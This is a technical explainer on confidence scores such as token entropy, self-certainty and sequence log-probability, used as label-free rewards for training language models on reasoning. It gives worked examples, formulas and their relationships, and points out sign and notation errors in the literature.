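# Confidence measures for language model outputs used as intrinsic rewards

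## What a confidence reward is

A confidence reward is a number, computed from a language model's own output probabilities, that a training algorithm tries to raise. It is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens at each step, and low when it spreads the probability widely. It can be computed without knowing whether the text is correct. Researchers took up such rewards in 2025 to improve reasoning on problems without an answer key. The same number can also be used to pick the best of several finished responses.

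### From logits to a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, producing probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. The software then draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

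*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the loop with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If it samples "all", it then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The second distribution is more peaked than the first, and in this narrow sense the model is more confident at that position. Because each token is sampled at random, one question can lead to many different responses. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it produces only one response.

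A response to a maths problem usually has two parts: a reasoning trace, in which the model works through the problem, and a final answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as two draws. The model first samples a trace given the question, then samples an answer given the question and the trace. The distribution over answers therefore depends on the trace. The model may give the answer 12 a probability of 0.9 after one trace and only 0.2 after another. Neither probability establishes whether 12 is correct, because that depends on the question and not on the model.

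### Selecting responses and rewarding them

In best-of-N selection, a user samples N responses to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed scoring responses by self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution lies from a uniform one. They drew 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on hard competition maths. Correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones, although some samples had spuriously high scores. Self-certainty takes almost no extra compute because the model already produces the distributions when it generates a response. The usual alternative is a separate reward model, which often needs as many parameters as the language model.

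Selection leaves the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score to change it. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Intuitor. In each training step, Intuitor samples seven responses, or rollouts, to each of 128 maths problems. It scores every rollout by self-certainty and compares the score with those of the other rollouts for the same problem. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring rollouts more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable, while a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. The next step uses fresh rollouts from the updated model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards differs only in the reward, which comes from a known answer or a set of program tests.

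A confidence score used for selection only has to put existing responses in a useful order. When the score is used as a reward, training shifts the model toward responses that score well, which also changes the probabilities used to compute the score. A score can therefore rank a fixed set of samples well and still lose its meaning once a model has trained on it. Good results in best-of-N selection are a reason to try a score as a reward, but they do not establish how it will behave during training.

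Researchers call these rewards intrinsic because they come from the model rather than from an outside check. In reinforcement learning, the word also has an older sense that covers bonuses for curiosity and novelty. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that the two kinds of reward can have opposite effects. Novelty bonuses send an agent toward unfamiliar states, whereas confidence rewards concentrate probability on what the model already tends to do.

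### Why labels may be missing

A verifiable reward checks an output against something that somebody usually has to supply. Zhao and colleagues note that mathematics problems need solutions from experts, and programming problems need thorough test suites and an environment to run them in. Checking may be automatic once these exist, but every new problem still needs its own answer or tests. Other tasks have no single answer to check against. A short story or a long session of using software can go well in several ways, and what counts as good depends on context.

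As models approach or pass expert level in a field, people also can no longer reliably tell which responses are correct. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give this problem and the cost of annotation as the main motive for training without labels. Yang and colleagues add that human inspection becomes more expensive as reasoning traces get longer, and that at expert level evaluators may need a model's help to find errors.

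He and colleagues also describe external rewards that need no human label for each response. A compiler can run a program, and the proof assistant Lean can check a formal proof. Such checkers don't exist for every task, whereas a token-level confidence score needs only a prompt and access to the model's probabilities.

Training with a confidence reward doesn't require correct answers, but testing whether it improves accuracy does. The case for these rewards is therefore best documented on tasks where correct answers are easiest to get. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested its entropy reward on school maths, competition maths and graduate-level science questions, all with known solutions. Zhao and colleagues did include one test of general instruction-following, with another model as judge.

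### The assumption behind every score

Prabhudesai and colleagues compare training with a confidence reward to taking an exam. A candidate with no outside help can only rework an answer until it seems certain, and the answer may still be wrong. Using any confidence score as a reward assumes that, among responses to the same question, the more confident ones are more often correct.

The assumption is limited to responses to the same question because both selection and the training step described above compare responses within one question. A model may be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, but that pattern would not help here. The assumption is also weaker than calibration, which requires that responses given 80% confidence be right 80% of the time. A model that overstates its confidence everywhere can still rank its responses correctly. However, no ranking helps if none of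 the sampled responses is correct.

A simple puzzle shows how the assumption can fail. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Suppose a model samples eight responses to the question of what the ball costs. Five answer ten cents, which is wrong, in a short stock phrasing where nearly every token has a probability above 0.9. Three set up an equation and reach the correct answer, five cents. Their reasoning is sound, but their token probabilities dip where there are several reasonable ways to continue, such as what to call the unknown or which term to move first. A score that averages over tokens therefore ranks the ten-cent responses higher. Best-of-eight selection with this score returns one wrong answer, but training on it makes the wrong answer more probable, so the next group of eight may hold only one correct response, and a later group none.

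There is no general reason for the assumption to hold. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, depends only on the model's probabilities, while correctness depends on the question. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues proved that a model can become less uncertain about its answer without becoming more likely, on average, to give the right one. They argue that the link between falling uncertainty and correctness comes from training. Pretraining on raw text rewards a model for predictable continuations, whether true or false. Later training on worked solutions with correct answers ties falling uncertainty to the truth.

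Their measurements mostly fit this account. At checkpoints along each reasoning trace, they estimated the entropy of the answer distribution and the surprisal (the negative log-probability) of the correct answer, then correlated the two. A positive correlation means the model became surer and more accurate together. The table shows some of the results for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for the algebra problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

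| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base | 0.68 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
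| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-7B | Reasoning-tuned | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Even the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen models show a strong positive link on the easier problems, where the Llama and Gemma base models show a negative one. Several early confidence-reward papers got their main results with Qwen models, so part of their success may come from the choice of model, although Zhao and colleagues report gains on Llama and OLMo models too. The last row is harder to explain. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute weak values on MATH to problems beyond a model's ability, which is plausible for small base models but seems less likely for a model specialised for reasoning. Their test is also only indirect evidence about confidence rewards, since it follows one trace through time and does not compare finished responses.

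He et al. tested the assumption more directly by training on one problem at a time. They took 25 problems from MATH500, a subset of MATH, and trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each separately for 100 epochs, with a confidence score as the only reward. The model's greedy answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its initial answer, whether or not it was correct. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the highest-scored rollout was usually correct.

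### Where the idea came from

Machine-learning researchers used a model's confidence as a training signal long before language models. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Compact Latent Space Clustering* (2018) traces the practice to Scudder's 1965 work on self-training, in which a classifier labels new data and adds its most confident labels to its own training set. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, gave the idea the form that later work adopted. They trained classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and penalized the entropy of the predictions for the unlabelled ones. The penalty pushes the boundary between classes into regions with little data, which helps if each class forms a separate cluster.

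The gains in their simulations were modest. Average error fell from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier that had every label, and unlabelled data helped most when the classes overlapped little. A more telling test was one they designed to make the method fail, in which the true class boundary cut through the middle of each cluster. Their tuning procedure used the labelled examples to set the weight of the penalty close to zero, so the method did no harm. Training on confidence alone provides no labelled examples for reducing the weight in this way.

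Later work found other weaknesses in the penalty. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains that a flexible network can keep the penalty low by bending its boundary around individual unlabelled points. Used alone, the penalty also had not performed as well as rival methods.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a trained image classifier to unfamiliar data without labels, by adjusting under 1% of its parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, Tent reached an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a baseline that only re-estimated the network's normalization statistics. For a single image, the objective can be minimized trivially by putting all the probability on the leading class, so Tent optimizes shared parameters over whole batches. Even so, when a classifier trained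 on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The classifier was already wrong most of the time, so entropy minimization had few correct predictions to reinforce. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey of later work, lists the accumulation of errors among the risks of the approach.

The language-model papers all appeared in 2025. Kang and colleagues published self-certainty as a selection score in February. In May, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, by Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reported training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with negative entropy as the only reward. The model matched or beat reinforcement-learning baselines that had 60,000 labelled examples. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues with the first study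 of entropy minimization in the post-training of language models, but notes that earlier work on learning from a single example had already found gains from an entropy loss alone. Prabhudesai and colleagues also used token entropy as a reward, and Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty.

Tent's classifier only makes predictions about images it is given, whereas a language model in reinforcement learning also writes the text over which the algorithm measures its confidence. Training can therefore raise the score by improving the reasoning or by making the text easier to predict.

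### One response or several

He and colleagues divide intrinsic rewards into two families. One is certainty-based rewards, which are calculated from the model's probabilities along a single response. Examples are token entropy, sample log-probability, self-certainty and the probability of a final answer after one trace. The training framework *DE-Venus* (2026) offers several of these rewards as interchangeable settings. It also pools similar statistics for each question to decide which questions to train on.

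Ensemble-based rewards measure agreement among several responses to the same question. The simplest is the majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to every rollout with the most frequent answer and 0 to the rest. Semantic entropy groups sampled outputs by meaning, so it can measure agreement between answers that are worded differently. Ensemble-based rewards take more computation than single-response scores because they need several samples before they can score any of them. Majority voting also needs a rule for extracting and comparing answers, which is easy to write for a maths problem that ends in a number but hard for an essay. A single-response score works on both, but it is affected by phrasing as well as substance, while a majority vote depends only on the answer. Both kinds of reward assume that confidence tends to indicate correctness. In the bat-and-ball example, five of the eight responses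 agree on ten cents, so the majority-vote reward also favours the wrong answer.

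## Computing the scores

Every single-response score is computed from the next-token distributions at the positions of the response. For a response of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, these form a grid of T × V probabilities. In the formulas below, pₜ(j) is the probability of vocabulary token j at position t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens, and yₜ is the token sampled there. All logarithms are natural, so entropies and log-probabilities are in nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits.

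### Getting the distributions

The software can compute the scores while it generates the response, as *ExTra* (2026) does with the mean token entropy it uses to judge partly finished solutions. Alternatively, a user can run the prompt and finished response through the model and get the logits for all positions at once. This requires an extra pass, but it avoids any filters that the generation software applied to the distributions. Either way, there is little reason to store the logits for the whole vocabulary at every position. For a thousand-token response and a vocabulary of 150,000, that would be 150 million numbers, or 600 megabytes at 32-bit precision, while each score requires keeping only one number per position.

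Logits and tokens are easy to misalign. The logits at each index predict the next token, so the distribution for the first response token is at the last token of the prompt. The pseudocode in *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) starts one row later and, read literally, leaves out the first response token. The score should exclude the prompt and any padding, as it does in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*. Most responses end with an end-of-text token, which a user should count in all responses or in none.

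Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four tokens and answers the bat-and-ball problem with "so five cents". "So" stands in for the reasoning trace and "five cents" is the answer. At the second position, the software happens to draw "five" although "ten" is more likely.

| Position | "so" | "five" | "ten" | "cents" | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | "so" |
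| 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | "five" |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | "cents" |

### Scores from the sampled tokens

The sample log-probability is the sum of log pₜ(yₜ) over the response. In the example, it is log 0.70 + log 0.40 + log 0.97 = −0.357 − 0.916 − 0.030 = −1.303 nats. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a mean log-probability of −0.434 nats per token. Neither can exceed zero, and values closer to zero mean more confidence.

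Exponentiating the negated mean log-probability gives the perplexity, which is 1.54 here. Perplexity can be read as an effective number of choices, so a model that always split its probability evenly between two tokens would have a perplexity of 2. Kang and colleagues note that perplexity and mean log-probability always select the same response, because one falls exactly when the other rises.

Exponentiating the sum gives the sequence probability, 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.97 = 0.272, which is the chance of getting the same three tokens if the model is sampled again. Li and colleagues train on this score and derive it from majority voting. The probability that two independent samples are identical is the sum of p(y)² over all possible responses y, which equals the average sequence probability of a sample. Raising that average therefore makes samples match more often, but they must match word for word,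 whereas majority voting compares only final answers.

Sequence probabilities become tiny for long responses. A thousand tokens at the example's average of −0.434 nats have a joint probability of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. In one version of their loss, Li and colleagues weight each response by its probability plus a small constant, such as 0.1. For any response with a probability far below 0.1, the constant makes up nearly all of the weight, so long responses get almost equal weights however confident the model was. The sample log-probability ranks responses in the same order and doesn't have this problem.

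### Scores from the distribution

The token entropy at position t is Hₜ = −Σⱼ pₜ(j) log pₜ(j). It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log V, when all tokens are equally likely. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the maximum is 1.386 nats. The three positions in the example have entropies of 0.940, 1.013 and 0.168, which average 0.707 nats. Since low entropy means high confidence, a reward uses the negative entropy.

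Self-certainty at position t is KL(U || pₜ) = −log V − (1/V) Σⱼ log pₜ(j). It is zero for a uniform distribution and has no upper limit. Entropy weights each log-probability by the token's own probability, whereas self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally. In the example, self-certainty is 0.430, 0.514 and 2.075 nats, an average of 1.006. The second position has higher entropy than the first, which indicates less confidence, but also higher self-certainty, which indicates more, because the two scores weight unlikely tokens differently.

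A third option is the gap between the two largest probabilities at each token. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) call this gap confidence disparity and average it over the tokens of the final answer. Over the whole example response, the gaps are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.96, with a mean of 0.553. The second gap is the probability of "ten" minus that of "five", because "ten" is more probable even though the response contains "five".

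van Niekerk and colleagues prefer the gap to the raw probability because a leading token can have a close rival. Their illustration is a token at 0.6 with a runner-up at 0.55, which is impossible because the two would add up to more than one. A leader at 0.6 is always at least 0.2 ahead. The argument does hold for smaller leads, such as their other example of 0.4 against 0.35.

Kang and colleagues also tested two less common scores. One is the sum of the squared probabilities at each position, which averages 0.625 in the example. The other, distributional perplexity, exponentiates the entropy at each position and then averages the results. They negate it so that higher values mean more confidence. Before negation, it is 2.17 in the example, while ordinary perplexity is 1.54, so the two are not interchangeable.

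### Answer probability

The probability of an answer after one reasoning trace is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For "five cents" after "so", this is 0.40 × 0.97 = 0.388. To compute the product, the user has to know where the answer starts and ends. Van Niekerk and colleagues append "So the answer is" to the finished response, let the model continue, and look for the resulting text in the original response.

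In He and colleagues' formulation, an answer's probability over all traces is the sum of the probabilities of every response that ends in that answer. There are too many such responses to list, so a user has to estimate the sum. One way is to sample several traces and average the answer's probability after each. If two more traces gave "five cents" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20, the estimate would be (0.388 + 0.60 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.396. Using the fraction of rollouts that end in the answer takes less computation, but with eight rollouts the estimate can only be a multiple of one eighth.

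The product also covers only one wording of the answer. If the model sometimes writes "5 cents" or "$0.05", the probability of "five cents" understates its confidence in the amount. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning.

### Sorting the scores

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, sort four of these scores by how much of the distribution they use and whether they depend on the sampled token. If the software had drawn "ten" instead of "five" at the second position of the example, the log-probability there would have been −0.693 instead of −0.916. The entropy, self-certainty and gap at that position would have stayed the same, although the different token could have changed the distributions after it.

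The scores also differ in how they combine positions. The table gives both properties, with the values for "so five cents".

| Score | Formula | Based on | Across positions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, mean | (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ | Whole distribution | Averaged | 0.707 nats |
| Token entropy, sum | Σₜ Hₜ | Whole distribution | Summed | 2.121 nats |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ [−log V − (1/V) Σⱼ log pₜ(j)] | Whole distribution | Averaged | 1.006 nats |
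| Top-two gap | (1/T) Σₜ [largest pₜ − second-largest pₜ] | Two largest probabilities | Averaged | 0.553 |
| Sample log-probability | Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | Sampled token | Summed | −1.303 nats |
| Mean log-probability | (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | Sampled token | Averaged | −0.434 nats |
| Perplexity | exp(−mean log-probability) | Sampled token | Averaged, then exponentiated | 1.54 |
| Sequence probability | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) | Sampled token | Multiplied | 0.272 |
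| Answer probability, one trace | Π pₜ(yₜ) over answer tokens | Sampled answer tokens | Multiplied | 0.388 |

### What "trajectory-level entropy" means

Strictly, trajectory entropy is a property of a model and a prompt, not of a single response. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) calls it sequence entropy and defines it as −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over every possible response y. Even the toy vocabulary allows 64 three-token responses, and a real model allows far too many responses to compute the sum.

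Agarwal and colleagues estimate the entropy of the model's distribution over responses by sampling responses and averaging their negative log-probabilities. With enough samples, this average approaches the true entropy. Their reward, however, has to score one response at a time, so it is that response's log-probability. A single log-probability measures only how likely the model was to write that response, whereas entropy also depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over other responses.

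Authors also disagree about whether to divide by the number of tokens. Agarwal and colleagues sum both log-probabilities and token entropies without dividing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, added the division for trajectory-level entropy and marked the formula as revised. He and colleagues and Jin and colleagues print the averaged version and credit it to Agarwal and colleagues without mentioning the change, though He and colleagues still refer in their main text to the "total" over the sequence. The choice can reverse a ranking, since three tokens with log-probabilities of −0.43 nats each have a higher sum than six tokens at −0.30 each, but a lower mean. A result for "trajectory-level entropy" in one of these papers may therefore not carry over to another.

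Several similar terms mean other things:

- *EDIS* (2026) uses "entropy trajectory" for the ordered list of token entropies, which in the example is 0.940, 1.013, 0.168.
- Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, use "sequence-level entropy" for a confidence signal that they build from token-level log-probabilities. But in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026), the "sequence-level variant" is Agarwal and colleagues' log-probability reward.
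- Zhang and colleagues use "policy entropy" for the mean token entropy over a whole dataset.
- Li and colleagues label the expected log-probability "Shannon entropy", although entropy is the negative of that quantity.
- Jin and colleagues average the top-two gap over the whole response instead of the answer, and in their description of the method they credit it to Li and colleagues, who use sequence probability.

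A measure's name is thus a poor guide to what a paper computed. It is safer to check which term the formula sums and whether it divides by length.

### Self-certainty from logits

Self-certainty has a simple form in terms of the logits z at a position. The softmax function makes each log-probability log p(j) = zⱼ − logsumexp(z), where logsumexp(z) is the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. The average log-probability over the vocabulary is therefore mean(z) − logsumexp(z). Putting this into the definition gives:

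KL(U || p) = logsumexp(z) − mean(z) − log V

The probabilities at the first position of the example could come from logits of 1.9459, 0, 0 and 0. Their logsumexp is 2.3026 and their mean is 0.4865, so self-certainty is 2.3026 − 0.4865 − 1.3863 = 0.430, as before. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change self-certainty, because the logsumexp and the mean shift by the same amount.

The logit form is also safer numerically because it never takes the logarithm of a tiny probability. Jin and colleagues measured an average self-certainty of 23.8 early in training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which implies an average log-probability of −24 or lower across the vocabulary. The smallest positive number in 16-bit half precision has a logarithm of about −16.6, so code that computed probabilities in that format before taking logarithms would round many of them to zero and return an infinite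 score.

The log V term is the same for every response from a given model, and Kang and colleagues note that leaving it out gives an equivalent score. In the example, the score without the term is 2.393 instead of 1.006. Readers who compare published scores should check whether they include the term.

Some papers print the formula with wrong signs. In the appendix by He and colleagues, the table that puts the rewards into a common framework adds log V instead of subtracting it, although the derivation a few pages later is correct. This mistake shifts every score by the same amount, so it cancels when training subtracts the group's mean. Jin and colleagues make a more serious error by writing the divergence as log V + (1/V) Σⱼ log p(j), which reverses every sign. Code that followed this formula would reward the least confident responses. The mistake is probably only in the text, because their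 reported values are positive and that expression can never be. Kang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues give correct formulas.

He et al. make a similar mistake with token entropy. They expand the negative entropy as −Σ p log p, which is the entropy itself, and carry the wrong sign into the next formula. Readers can catch all three mistakes by checking that a uniform distribution has a self-certainty of zero and that a peaked distribution gets a higher reward than a flat one under either score.

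### Truncation, temperature and vocabulary

Generation software often excludes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probabilities of excluded tokens to zero and rescale those of the kept tokens. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single excluded token makes self-certainty infinite.

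The other scores stay finite, but the filter changes them and accounts for part of the apparent confidence. With top-p at 0.9, only "cents" remains at the third position of the example, so the entropy there falls to zero and the gap rises to one. The second position keeps "ten" and "five", with probabilities of 0.556 and 0.444, and its entropy drops from 1.013 to 0.687 nats.

The remedy is to compute the scores from the logits before truncation, even if the software samples after it. Kang and colleagues presumably did this, since they sampled with top-p at 0.9 and still reported finite self-certainty. If a commercial interface returns only the few largest log-probabilities at each position, these are enough to compute the top-two gap, usually the sample log-probability, and sometimes a fair approximation of entropy. They are not enough to compute self-certainty, which depends on every token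 in the vocabulary.

The software divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. Temperatures below one make the distribution more peaked. A temperature of 0.5 changes the second position of the example as follows.

| Score at position 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.013 | 0.734 |
| Self-certainty | 0.514 | 1.535 |
| Top-two gap | 0.100 | 0.217 |
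| Log-probability of "five" | −0.916 | −0.953 |

The first three scores show more confidence at the lower temperature, but the log-probability shows less, because lowering the temperature took probability away from "five". Changing the temperature can therefore reorder responses as well as rescale their scores. Published settings vary. Li and colleagues sampled at 0.5 and also divided the logits by the temperature when scoring. Kang and colleagues sampled at 0.6, and Jin and colleagues trained at 1.0. Scoring everything at 1.0, whatever the sampling temperature, is a simple way to keep results comparable.

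Scores from models with different vocabularies are not comparable either. The maximum token entropy, log V, grows only slowly with vocabulary size, but self-certainty can change a lot. If the first position of the example had a fifth token with a probability of one in a million, its entropy would barely change, but its self-certainty would rise from 0.430 to 2.607. This can happen in practice because some developers pad a model's output layer with entries that correspond to no real token, and including those entries changes the score.

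Per-token scores are also hard to compare between models because tokenizers split text differently. A word that is one token for one model may be three for another, and the second and third tokens are often easy to predict. The model with shorter tokens can then have a higher mean log-probability even if both models give the whole word the same probability.

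## How the scores are related mathematically

Most of the single-response scores are different averages of the same log-probabilities. A few identities connect them and show which are interchangeable and which can give conflicting assessments of the same response. The identities also show what a training algorithm optimizes when it uses a score as its reward, which is not always the score's average value.

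In the formulas for a single position, p is the next-token distribution, pₖ is the probability of token k, and H is the entropy of p.

### Log-probability and token entropy

The software draws token k with probability pₖ, and that token then adds log pₖ to the sample log-probability. The average contribution is therefore the negative of the token entropy:

E[log p(y)] = Σₖ pₖ log pₖ = −H

At the first position of "so five cents", the software draws "so" 70% of the time, with a log-probability of −0.357, and each of the other three tokens 10% of the time, with a log-probability of −2.303. The average log-probability is −0.940, which is the negative of the token entropy at that position, 0.940 nats.

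The identity holds only if the software samples from the same distribution it scores. If it samples the second position at a temperature of 0.5 but scores at 1.0, the average log-probability is −0.807 rather than −1.013, the negative of the entropy in nats. The lower temperature makes the software draw "ten" and "five" more often, and these have the highest log-probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the software always draws "ten", so the log-probability is −0.693. The sampling settings alone can therefore make a model look more confident by log-probability than by entropy.

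### Entropy over whole responses

The same identity holds at every position of a response. Given the tokens before position t, the expected log-probability of the next token is −Hₜ. Adding up the positions and averaging over responses gives the chain rule for entropy:

H(Y) = E[−log p(y)] = E[Σₜ Hₜ]

A single response gives two estimates of the trajectory entropy H(Y): the response's negative log-probability and the sum of its token entropies. For "so five cents" these are 1.303 and 2.121 nats. Both estimates are right on average, but the first is lower here because the tokens drawn were more probable than average.

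The negative log-probability of one sampled response is a noisy estimate of the trajectory entropy. If the three distributions in the example stayed the same regardless of which tokens were sampled, the trajectory entropy would be 2.121 nats, and single-response estimates would have a standard deviation of 1.36 nats. Averaging the estimates from eight responses would reduce the standard deviation to 0.48 nats.

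The sum of token entropies is often steadier than the log-probability, though not always, because it doesn't depend on which token the software drew at each position. Suppose a model gives a probability of one quarter to each of four responses. One is the single token "a", and the other three start with "b". Every response has a log-probability of −1.386, so the log-probability estimate has no noise. The sum of token entropies does vary, from 0.562 nats for "a" to 1.661 for the others.

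The summed negative log-probability and summed token entropy of a response have the same expected value, but dividing each by the response's length breaks this equality if lengths vary. Suppose a model ends its response immediately with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes one word and then always stops. Counting the end-of-text token, responses have one or two tokens. Both sums average 0.325 nats, but after division by length, the negative log-probability averages 0.278 and the token entropy 0.179. The first average is higher because the unlikely response is also the shorter one, so its large negative log-probability is divided by one instead of two. This difference remains even with unlimited samples.

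### Two divergences from the uniform distribution

Putting the uniform distribution U into the formula for the KL divergence gives:

KL(p || U) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / (1/V)) = log V − H

Negative entropy is KL(p || U) minus a constant, whereas self-certainty is KL(U || p), the same divergence in the opposite direction. He and colleagues write that minimizing entropy is functionally similar to maximizing the divergence from a uniform distribution. The two are exactly equivalent if the divergence is KL(p || U), but only roughly so if it is self-certainty.

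Two distributions over four tokens show how much the scores can differ. Distribution A is the one that produced "cents" in the example, with its tokens reordered.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 |
| Token entropy | 0.168 nats | 0.708 nats |
| KL(p \|\| U) | 1.219 nats | 0.679 nats |
| Self-certainty, KL(U \|\| p) | 2.08 nats | 2.42 nats |
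| Top-two gap | 0.96 | 0 |

The model is much more confident under A by entropy but more confident under B by self-certainty, even though the next token under B is close to a coin toss. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so the improbable ones dominate the score. A has three tokens with a log-probability of −4.61, and B has two at −6.91. The score depends very little on how the leading tokens divide the rest of the probability.

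With a real vocabulary, this dependence on the tail is even stronger. Suppose a handful of leading tokens have nearly all the probability, and the remaining tens of thousands share a small amount ε. If they share it evenly, self-certainty is approximately log(1/ε), regardless of the number of leading tokens, so a tail with 3% of the probability gives about 3.5 nats. An uneven tail increases self-certainty by the divergence from an even tail to the actual one. With an even tail, Jin and colleagues' average of 23.8 nats would require ε to be about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so much of that average probably came from uneven probabilities among tokens the model almost never writes.

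It is not obvious why self-certainty, KL(U || p), should indicate a correct answer. Kang and colleagues motivate it by treating the uniform distribution U as maximum uncertainty and measuring how far the model's distribution p is from it. That argument works equally well for KL(p || U), and they chose between the two based on their experiments.

Self-certainty and KL(p || U) always give the same ranking when the vocabulary has only two tokens, because both increase with the larger probability. They also agree on how to rank distributions that differ only in temperature. However, KL(p || U) can't exceed log V, whereas self-certainty grows without limit as any one token's probability approaches zero.

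A group-relative advantage stays the same if every reward in the group is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. Negative entropy and KL(p || U) differ only by a constant, so they are equivalent rewards under an algorithm such as GRPO. Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty with an entropy reward. Their printed entropy formula has an extra division by the vocabulary size, which does not affect the advantages. It also has a minus sign in front of Σ p log p, which would reward high entropy. Their code presumably had the right sign, because the model ended up repeating a single character, as one would expect from minimizing entropy.

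### How the scores respond to the logits

The gradient of a score with respect to logit k is the rate at which the score rises as that logit rises. For self-certainty, it follows directly from the logit form, logsumexp(z) − mean(z) − log V. The derivative of logsumexp(z) is pₖ and that of the mean is 1/V, so the gradient is:

pₖ − 1/V

Negative entropy can be written as Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ − logsumexp(z). Differentiating this, and using the fact that raising one logit lowers every other token's probability, gives:

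pₖ (log pₖ + H)

The table gives both gradients for four distributions.

| Distribution | Token's probability | Self-certainty gradient | Negative-entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | +0.720 | +0.133 |
| | 0.01 | −0.240 | −0.044 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.499 | +0.249 | +0.006 |
| | 0.001 | −0.249 | −0.006 |
| 0.6, 0.398, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.6 | +0.350 | +0.106 |
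| | 0.398 | +0.148 | −0.093 |
| | 0.001 | −0.249 | −0.006 |
| 0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.9997 | +0.750 | +0.003 |
| | 0.0001 | −0.250 | −0.001 |

In the last distribution, the model is almost certain of one token. The entropy gradient is nearly zero because there is little entropy left to remove. The self-certainty gradient is close to its largest possible value, so self-certainty keeps rewarding lower probabilities for the other tokens long after this stops visibly affecting what the model writes.

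The third distribution also shows that raising the logit of the second most likely token increases self-certainty but decreases negative entropy. Self-certainty increases with the logit of any token that has a probability above 1/V, which in a real vocabulary includes tokens that the model would pick once in a hundred thousand draws. Negative entropy increases only with the logits of tokens that have a probability above e⁻ᴴ, which is 0.503 here.

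Following the self-certainty gradient still raises the leader's logit faster than the runner-up's, so the ratio between the two grows, at nearly the same rate as under negative entropy (0.202 against 0.199). A small step along this gradient at one position never increases entropy. Entropy falls at the rate Σₖ pₖ²(log pₖ + H), which is the covariance of pₖ and log pₖ for tokens drawn from p and can't be negative because the two quantities always rise together. Self-certainty and negative entropy can therefore rank two distributions in opposite order, as with A and B, and still both increase under the same small change to the logits.

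### What training on a score optimizes
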